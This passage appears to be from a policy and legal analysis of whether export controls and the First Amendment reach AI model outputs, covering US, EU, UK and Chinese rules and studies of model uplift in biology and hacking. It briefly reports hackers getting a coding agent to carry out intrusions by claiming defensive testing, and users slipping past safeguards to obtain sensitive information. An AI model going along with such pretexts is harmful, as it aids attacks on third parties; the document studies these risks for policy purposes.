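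While the appeal was pending, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules were lighter in some respects and expressly left printed code uncontrolled, but posting encryption code online still generally required a license unless the poster blocked foreign access. Because of the change, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) without reaching the constitutional questions. Commerce also classified the diskette as controlled, and one of its officials, James Lewis, cited Richey's decision as authority that the new rules were constitutional. The government noted in a later motion to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that nobody had reversed that decision. But it is one trial judge's opinion, and no other court has to follow it.

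Daniel Bernstein's challenge was more successful at first. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of the three. In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, and that the licensing rules, which the Commerce Department administered by then, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel rejected the government's argument that code is different because it can control a machine, reasoning that a small amount of "direct functionality" does not remove the protection for the code's expressive content.

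The panel also found that the rules lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Under those safeguards, a licensing office must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the office must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

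In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 Commerce loosened the rules again, letting people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they told the government where it was. The larger group never ruled. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is no longer binding anywhere, though it is often cited as establishing that code is speech, and other judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

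The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a license for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. But it chose intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security can outweigh the speaker's interest if the government shows that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the government had shown this.

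### Gun files and *Stagg*

In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files that let people make plastic guns on 3D printers. The next year the State Department warned the company that it might have exported technical data without permission. The company took the files down, later sued, and asked for an order letting it publish while the case continued. The trial court refused. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal because files released in error could never be recalled, but it did not decide the First Amendment question.

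The two sides settled in 2018, but the company sued again after other litigation blocked the promised changes. The government eventually moved most of the files from the ITAR to the EAR. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims against the State Department's old rules as moot. The case therefore gives little guidance on whether the government may license gun files, although the 2016 ruling shows why a judge might hesitate to allow the release of a dangerous model output during litigation.

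*Stagg* ended similarly. The law firm that wanted to use public-domain data in its talks also asked for a declaration that ITAR licensing was unconstitutional. It pointed out that the State Department may refuse a license whenever a refusal is "otherwise advisable", which hardly limits officials. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in 2020 that the firm did not need a license, so it had no injury and could not challenge the system. A trial judge had earlier refused to suspend licensing for all privately generated technical data, because doing so would likely harm national security. An AI company whose model produces new data for a listed engine would plainly need a license, so it could press the constitutional claim that *Stagg* left undecided.

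### Is a model's output speech?

In all these cases a person had written or chosen the information, whereas a model's answer has no human author in the ordinary sense. That difference matters less if courts focus on the text. In *Bernstein* the government contrasted code with blueprints, recipes and "how-to" manuals, which it accepted as forms of expression, and a production method for a turbine blade is a how-to manual. But courts usually ask whose speech the government is restricting, and the developer, the user and the reader might each object.

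The developer can say that it spent months deciding what its model should and should not say, and that the model's answers express those decisions. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what answers people may get. An article in Lawfare goes further and treats language models themselves as a form of "pure speech" because of what they are made of, so courts would have to apply strict scrutiny to any regulation of them. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a First Amendment problem in regulating the documents in which companies set out a model's values.

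The developer's claim is good for those documents, which people wrote, and for a deliberate policy such as refusing to write propaganda. It is much weaker for a blade design that no employee intended, saw or understood. The claim is also hard to combine with the developer's best defense to the charge of being an exporter, which is that it never decided to send anyone a blade design. Calling the design its own speech implies that the developer chose to communicate it.

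Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, but not the model itself as a speaker. On this view, a model is a tool like a camera. If an engineer in Ohio uses one to draft an article about casting and then publishes it, a rule that blocks the draft restricts her speech. Her claim depends on using the model to express something, which someone who asks how to make blades in order to manufacture them isn't doing.

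An American may have a right to read a model's answer even if the model has no right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the addressees' right to receive the mail, so the foreign senders' rights did not matter. By the same reasoning, an American reader's claim does not depend on the model having rights, intentions or opinions. This is probably the best argument for protecting outputs, since it requires only that someone wants to read them.

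The contrary view is that speech requires someone who means to communicate. A thermostat's display, for example, conveys information, but the thermostat is not expressing itself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words generated by a language model should count. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise argues that AI output is generally not protected human expression.

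The same article concedes that regulating outputs can burden people's tools for expression and their rights as listeners. It concludes that courts should review such rules leniently, often under intermediate scrutiny. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how strong a justification the government needs for a control. A requirement to license every answer about jet engines would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, but a narrower licensing requirement for complete production methods might well survive intermediate scrutiny.

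Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine, unlike source code, which programmers also use to talk to one another. A model's answer in English, by contrast, only informs a reader. Code that a model writes falls between weights and English answers, because a user who asks for an attack program gets source code that she can read, as in Schneier's book, and that a computer can run with very little extra work, as with Karn's diskette.

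### When the reader is a foreigner

A reader abroad has little, if any, First Amendment claim. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and in 1981 the Department of Justice reached a similar conclusion about foreign arms makers' right to receive information from Americans. An engineer in Brazil therefore probably has no claim as a user or as a reader. That leaves the developer, which keeps its own rights when it speaks to foreigners but has the weakest argument that the answer is its speech.

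If the engineer is a Brazilian living in Ohio, both she and the colleagues she talks to can object to a license requirement on First Amendment grounds, because the Supreme Court has long held that the amendment protects foreigners who live in the United States. Deemed exports are therefore more open to constitutional challenge than ordinary exports, even though the EAR treat the two as nearly the same.

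Americans can also object if a control aimed at foreigners cuts off their own access to a model, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone. The government could reply that its order did not require this and that Anthropic did it because it could not check users' nationality. That reply would be reasonable the first time, but less so if officials knew that every such order would have the same effect.

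### The government's best case

The government would have its strongest case defending a control on specific functional details that applies when the provider knows the foreign recipient is dangerous. It could start with *Edler*, since advice to a missile maker is part of the conduct of making missiles, just as telling a bank robber where the guards stand is part of the robbery. It could then rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on speech that was far more innocent.

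The plaintiffs in that case wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The United States had designated the party a terrorist organization, and a federal statute made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Court accepted that the statute restricted speech because of its content and applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. It still upheld the ban, deferring to the judgment of Congress and the executive branch that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence.

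If Congress can forbid lessons in peaceful negotiation, it can presumably forbid lessons in making missiles. The statute also distinguished specialized knowledge from general knowledge, much as the ITAR separate technical data from what universities teach. But the Court stressed that the law covered only speech coordinated with groups the government had named, that speakers had to know whom they were helping, and that they could still say whatever they liked on their own. A letter requiring a license for answers to a named weapons program would closely resemble that law, but the June 2026 order did not, because it covered every foreign person in the world.

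*Humanitarian Law Project* also weakens the government's position in one way. In *Karn*, Richey held that an export control is content-neutral if officials are not trying to suppress an idea. In *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered whether the speakers' right to speak depended on what they said. Whether a model's answer needs a license depends entirely on its content, so courts today might apply a stricter test than Richey did. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights.

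### Safeguards for a license

Officials could avoid some of these problems by designing the license better. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, since a court could strike down a licensing system without them if it later decided that weights were speech. *Freedman* supplies the basic protections, which are a short deadline, quick review by a court, and a burden of proof on the government. In 1978 the Justice Department recommended similar protections for the ITAR's controls on cryptography, along with more precise standards for refusing a license.

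The June 2026 order had none of these protections. It had no expiry date, did not require the government to go to court, and gave Anthropic no standard to meet. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) says that by October the administration had a de facto licensing system for AI models but had not published its framework. A developer cannot easily show that an official has departed from an unpublished standard.

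*Freedman*'s safeguards would suit weights fairly well, because a company releases a few major models a year, each file exists before its release, and a judge could review a refusal within weeks. They do not suit individual outputs, because even a one-day deadline for review would make the model useless for conversation.

Licensing could work for model outputs if the government licensed categories instead of individual answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could name a narrow subject, such as complete production methods for blades above the listed endurance, and ask a court to order providers to filter it. A judge would then examine the filter's scope and how often it wrongly blocks answers. The order could expire after a year unless BIS justified it again. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for models if it had adequate procedures, even if the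 First Amendment protects outputs.

The government could instead drop licenses for individual answers and punish harmful ones afterward. That avoids a prior restraint in name, but strict liability could produce much the same result. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished stocking an obscene book whether or not the seller knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that such a law would lead booksellers to stock only what they had read. A provider that faces a penalty of hundreds of thousands of dollars for an answer it never saw has a similar reason to block anything about engines. Requiring proof that the provider knew, or had reason to know, as *Edler* did for information with peaceful uses, would reduce that pressure.

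### The exemption for informational materials

Sanctions law has a protection for speech that export-control law lacks. The emergency-powers statute behind most US sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the President restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. Congress added this limit, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, Fable and its outputs are arguably informational materials, and Legion made this argument in its complaint.

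In 2020 two federal judges read the exemption broadly, holding that it probably barred the government's restrictions on TikTok because the videos users share are informational materials. But the Treasury reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the parties make their deal. A model's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it, so under that reading it looks more like a commissioned report, which would not be exempt. The statute's text has no such condition, and a court might reject the Treasury's reading.

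The exemption also excludes information that the export-control laws restrict for national-security reasons, so it would protect the pancake recipe but not the blade method. Nor could it have defeated the June order directly, because the order's legal basis was different. Commerce relied on the emergency-powers statute for its encryption rules in the 1990s, but since 2018 the EAR have rested mainly on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent exemption. A company would have to persuade a court that Congress did not mean to let Commerce use that Act to impose restrictions it had forbidden the President to impose under the emergency-powers statute.

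### Getting into court

Someone who objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from such review, and the ITAR do the same for the State Department's licensing decisions. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) observed that raising a constitutional claim was about the only way for an exporter to get a hearing, which helps explain why the encryption cases were about free speech.

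The Arms Export Control Act separately bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles "in regulations". Karn argued that this bar protected only the published list, and that a court could still decide whether his diskette was on it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, fearing a flood of lawsuits. It cited a criminal case in which an exporter of laser mirrors could not challenge the Commerce Department's finding that the control list covered them. If courts treated a model's answer the same way, a provider might be unable to dispute an official's view that the text was "required" for a listed blade. Karn's reading seems closer to the statute's words, and it suits outputs better because no regulation will list a particular answer.

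Two kinds of claim remain. Courts still hear constitutional claims, as both sides accepted in *Karn*. They may also hear a claim that an agency has plainly exceeded the power Congress gave it. The D.C. Circuit allowed one in a 1988 export case, *Dart v. United States*. A company that received a letter like Anthropic's could therefore argue that Congress never let BIS regulate remote use of a model, but it probably could not argue that BIS had misjudged how dangerous a jailbreak was.

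## How do the EU, the UK and China treat the same question?

Model providers in the EU, the UK and China face much the same question as those in the United States. The answer depends on how the law defines technology, whether making technology available online is an export, whether the law covers help given as a service, and whether any rule mentions model outputs.

| | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
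| What is technology? | Specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods | Nearly the same | Whatever the lists describe |
| Is making it available online an export? | Yes, to people outside the EU | It can be | Deploying a listed model abroad is; remote use is not |
| Is help given as a service covered? | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if it transfers technology |
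| Does a rule name model outputs? | Not in the regulation | Not in the main order | Not in the October 2026 announcement |

### The European Union

EU Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items from every member state. It uses the Wassenaar definition of technology and the "required" test, and its numbering matches the American list, so entry 9E003 covers turbine blades on both. A complete, unpublished production method that exceeds the listed endurance is controlled in France for the same reason as in the United States. If the blade is for a fighter, the regulation does not apply. Member states license military technology under national law, so a French provider and a Swedish one could get different answers about the same text.

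The regulation defines "export" more broadly than the EAR do. Its definition covers electronic transmission out of the EU and "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU. An answer sent from Paris to Brazil is a transmission, so if it contains the blade method, the provider has exported that method.

The words "making available" matter more for the model itself. They more likely cover a file that a foreigner can open or download, since a chatbot's user never gets the software. But a regulator could argue that a company also makes its software available by letting foreigners run it on the company's server. A European official who wanted to require a licence for remote use would therefore have more text to rely on than BIS had in June 2026.

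For electronic transfers, the exporter is whoever "decides to transmit" the technology or to make it available. A developer may meet this definition by deciding to open its service to users outside the EU, even if it never decided to send anyone a blade design.

Citizenship matters much less under the EU regulation than under US law. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so a Brazilian engineer at a laboratory in Paris can read the blade method without this counting as an export. The regulation also provides no obvious basis for an order like the one in June, which cut off a company's foreign employees.

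The EU's definition of technical assistance includes advice, training and consulting "by electronic means", which fits a long troubleshooting conversation with a model fairly well. But the EU controls assistance only for listed items, and only if the provider knows, or the authorities have told it, that the items may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, such as military use in a country under an arms embargo. Information in the public domain is exempt. Using a model to paraphrase a library book for a foreign air force is therefore less likely to breach this regulation than the ITAR's rule on defense services, although national arms laws may be stricter.

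The regulation defines public-domain information much as the EAR define published information. That definition covers an answer that repeats a handbook, but it may not cover publishing something new. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before publishing how his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the issue. A user in Rotterdam who wants to post a model's unpublished blade method on an open website might therefore need an export license, whereas an American could post it freely under the EAR.

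### Applying the lists to data and models

The regulation has no provision on text that a model writes, and SIPRI finds that many states are unclear about how the shared control lists apply even to algorithms, training data and trained models. Under the Wassenaar text, technical data can take the form of "models", among other things, and SIPRI thinks this could conceivably include AI models. The word long predates language models, however, at least in the American rules.

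SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of a system's development. A basic learning algorithm has so many applications that it will seldom be "required" for a listed item. Training data is better evidence of purpose, because people select, structure and label it with a goal in mind. Many arms producers build or commission their own datasets, which makes the purpose easier to establish. The method works poorly for general-purpose models sold off the shelf, even though armed forces may use them too. SIPRI accepts that controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

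An output's only development history of this kind is its prompt. The prompt may show what the answer was for, but not whether the answer's method would make a blade exceed the listed endurance.

Enforcement is hard even for models, because authorities cannot see an electronic transfer at a border. SIPRI says they must rely on specialized audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. It recommends clearer guidance on "required" technology and "specially designed" software, new list entries for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and wider controls on military end uses. Of these, the guidance on "required" technology would help most with outputs.

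### The United Kingdom

British law grew out of the same European rules and remains close to them. The Export Control Order 2008 is the main instrument in England, Wales and Scotland, while the EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland. *Owning the Code, Losing Control* (Azman, 2025), a barrister's analysis of how these laws apply to AI, explains that the British definition of technology covers specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods or software.

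Azman says that transferring a model "by email, API, cloud, remote access" can amount to an export of controlled technology. This is true of emailing the model's files or putting them in a shared folder. It is doubtful for an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts to the model and receive answers without receiving the model itself. Azman doesn't distinguish between these cases and cites no decision by the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing office, that treats remote use as an export of the model.

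Azman's analysis is more helpful on outputs because it discusses them directly. Azman argues that a result is not public just because its sources are, so if a model turns open papers into "new, non-public technical outputs" relevant to a controlled use, sending those outputs abroad may need a license. This matches the distinction between form and content that the American court drew in *Stagg*. However, it is a barrister's opinion, and the order itself does not mention AI outputs.

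In a hypothetical example from the analysis, a research consortium trains a model on public papers to find heat-resistant materials, and the model identifies a structure that could survive rocket exhaust. When the consortium tries to license the model to a foreign aerospace firm, officials require an export license because of what the model can design.

That is hard to support from the definition. The recipe for the material may well be specific information for a listed item, but a model that could produce the recipe is not itself that information. If the ability to produce controlled text were enough, nearly every capable general-purpose model would need a license, but Azman says that most AI models do not currently trigger licensing. The example is easier to defend if the consortium built the model specially for designing listed materials, because the model could then be controlled as software.

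For unlisted items, the British rules depend on end use. An exporter needs a license if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction. Azman gives the example of a harmless civil-aerospace model whose prospective buyer turns out to make parts for nuclear-capable missiles. The 2008 Order has a similar rule for technical assistance, which is the part of the Order most likely to cover a model's advice when the answer contains no listed technology. Grounds for suspicion can be enough, so a conversation that a filter has flagged but nobody has read might worry a British provider more than an American one.

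Azman's statement that Great Britain has no general catch-all for conventional military uses overstates the gap. Since May 2022 the government has been able to require a license for unlisted items meant for the armed forces, police or security services of countries under an arms embargo, and for this purpose it counts China among them. It imposes the requirement by informing the exporter, rather like an American is-informed letter, but for particular destinations and users.

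Britain can also stop a transfer by controlling who acquires the technology. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers may block the sale or licensing of software, algorithms and other intellectual property. They first blocked a pure licensing deal under the act in 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing imaging technology to a Chinese company. China's new rules reflect a similar concern with ownership.

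### China's draft catalogue

China has two sets of rules that could apply to a model's answer. One is the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers dual-use and military items, including technical data about them. It applies to transfers out of China and also to items that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners, which resembles the American deemed-export rule. An unpublished method for a listed engine part would fall under this law.

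The other set is a catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts for export. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that nobody may export prohibited technologies and that exporting restricted ones requires a license. Companies may export other technologies freely if they register the contract. The catalogue's underlying regulations count "technical services" as a way of transferring technology, so a Chinese consultant who teaches a restricted process to a foreign client is exporting it.

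On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), issued Announcement No. 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It proposes additions to the catalogue, which have no force until the ministries adopt them. It also creates a temporary duty, effective the same day, to register certain exports.

The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26.

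Chinese press accounts give the thresholds. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, the figure that the withdrawn American rule on weights also used;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights);
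- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The ranking condition is odd, since a model could become controlled, or stop being controlled, because a competitor released something better.

A model's classification would also depend on its training data. China's data laws have a category of "important" data and a more sensitive category of "core" data. A model that provides services after training on important data would be restricted whatever its size, and one trained on core data would be prohibited. One of several tests for agents is whether the system can break a task into a chain of 20 or more steps with stated rates of accuracy. An agent that performs well enough would move from restricted to prohibited if its main use is in defense, core government work or critical infrastructure.

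The announcement does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the announcement controls only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, and not the published versions of the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its developer has published the complete weights.

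财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet Caixin, says that companies that open-source a restricted model in the future would get automatic licenses. The ministry expects these to be issued almost as soon as a company files. Companies would still need a license to publish a listed model's weights, however, and the government could stop granting licenses automatically. Under the EAR, by contrast, publishing technology generally takes it out of the rules.

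### The registration duty already in force

Since October 16, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first on a Commerce Ministry website. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. It also covers exports already under way on that date. The company must identify the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

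The background to the rule on foreign owners is the attempted sale of Manus, an AI agent built in China. Its developers moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. 荣 sees the new list as a way to tell companies in advance which technologies the state regards as core national assets.

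On October 22, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. So the duty had not stopped exports in its first week. The explainer also said that companies that had raised concerns while the ministries were preparing the draft now cared more about whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

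The public comment period ended on November 15, but under the announcement the registration duty remains in place until a revised catalogue takes effect.

### Does the draft reach answers or remote use?

China's commerce ministry has given a clearer answer on remote use than any American agency. Its spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad meets that test, although a company that uses its own foreign cloud may qualify for an automatic license. Offering the same model through an API, an app, a website or online software, or putting a light version on a user's device, does not meet the test.

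So if Fable 5 were a Chinese model in the restricted class, the engineer in Brazil could use it without an export license. BIS's cloud-computing opinions point to roughly the same result, but Anthropic understood the June order to mean the opposite. China has a commercial reason to allow such use, because its companies sell remote use to foreigners. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models before the registration, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

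The spokesperson described the exemption for restricted models, not prohibited ones, so the status of remote access to a model trained on core data is less certain. The exemption also comes from an answer to a journalist's question and does not appear in the main text of the announcement.

The draft has no separate rule for outputs. The ministry has said that products made with a listed technology fall outside the controls, and a model's answer is arguably such a product. But the exemption for remote use means only that these services are not exports of *large-model* technology. If a Chinese model gave a foreigner an unpublished method for making a listed solar cell, the answer might still transfer the solar technology. The same gap exists for two of the draft's own AI entries, which cover generating malicious code and finding software vulnerabilities. A malicious program that a model writes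 may be only a product, but an explanation of how to build a system that generates such programs looks much more like the listed technology.

The exemption would also mean that this catalogue does not stop foreigners from distilling Chinese models through an API, which is consistent with the Chinese officials' defense of distillation as a standard technique.

### Building models at home

Most countries have no leading AI developer, and the June order raised the question of whether they could rely on a foreign one. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper from the University of Surrey in Britain, notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or contractual remedy. It argues that if defenders come to need such models to find weaknesses in power grids and hospitals before attackers do, a letter from a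 foreign government can take away part of a country's defenses.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a growing danger more than a present one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. They also doubt that a smaller country can train new models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of training the most advanced ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run them. A smaller country can realistically run models on its own servers and govern how its institutions use them. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing capacity with neighbors and keeping open-weight models (those with published weights) in reserve.

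The reserve is weaker than the models it would replace, though it has some use. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break into. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, run with their safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times in ten. In a separate test on 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about half.

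A country that relies on Kimi K3 also relies on China. Nobody can recall weights it has already downloaded, but under the October draft, releasing a stronger successor could require a Chinese license. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models. A country that trained its own model would probably use American-designed chips, which the EAR already cover.

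## Would controls on outputs improve security, and could they be applied?

A control on model outputs is worth having if it keeps useful knowledge from people who would misuse it and providers can apply it without withholding too much from everyone else. Most of the evidence on the first point comes from biology and hacking, where researchers have measured how much models help users. There is much less evidence on aerospace and weapons engineering, which make up much of the control lists.

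### The security case

A model can fit its advice to a user's own materials and equipment, and revise it after each failed attempt. A stolen drawing is fixed, and may call for an alloy that the thief cannot buy or a furnace that she does not have. Just Security's article treats such tailored help as perhaps the most significant threat from outputs, and adds that it is hard to detect. Investigators can trace a shipment, an email or a meeting, but questioning a public chatbot leaves little evidence that anyone outside the provider could find.

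The provider can detect a good deal of misuse, however. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a case from September 2025, when Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about thirty organizations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had told the model that the work was defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the hackers broke into a few of their targets. So a foreign state has already used an American model remotely in the way that supporters of controls fear. But Anthropic caught the hackers because they were using its own service, which is a reason for caution about any control that pushes foreign users toward published models.

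The help that AI models give is also getting better. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 for a full attempt. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers associate with real-world risk.

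### Does written advice help beginners?

Critics of controls reply that written advice is of limited use to people who lack practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory test of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

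Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This is no evidence that the models helped, and only weak evidence that they didn't, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models were also further ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from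 0.74 (a lower chance of success) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows things that are hard to describe in text.

That upper limit gives some idea of the danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold benefit. The mid-2025 models probably provided much less than that.

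The newer models may be closer to it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks. At one step, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which requires analysis and no manual skill. Many of the people with models who appeared to have chosen correctly had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so fewer had failed at the laboratory bench than the original data suggested. Those data showed 56 people choosing correctly and 12 of them going on to succeed, but only 29 had started the bench work with the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about double what the original count implied.

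Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, but also found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore better evidence about mid-2025 models than about whether the need for practical skill will remain a barrier.

Models already made a large difference in 2025 on work that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own. About 90 percent of participants reported little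 difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The result does not conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because participants in this study did not have to make anything.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that also involved no laboratory work. The developer, Reflection, compared how well its own model, Beam, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was far from the rest. Given those limitations, it would have been safer to call the trial inconclusive.

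### What the biology trials leave out

Export rules mostly target foreign companies, armed forces and weapons programs, which employ people with years of practice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial of novices could miss that benefit.

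"Practical skill" also covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. A foreign engine maker with a good foundry has people who can do both, and may lack only the one method that a competitor has never published. The argument from practical skill is therefore weakest for the recipients that matter most for export control.

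The biology trials also used the internet as their comparison. Such a trial will find no benefit if a textbook or video teaches a technique as well as a model does, but a technique taught that way is usually public and so not controlled. None of these trials measured how much controlled answers help, which would require giving experienced engineers an unpublished problem, with and without a model, and checking whether the resulting part worked.

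### Hacking and the foreign alternatives

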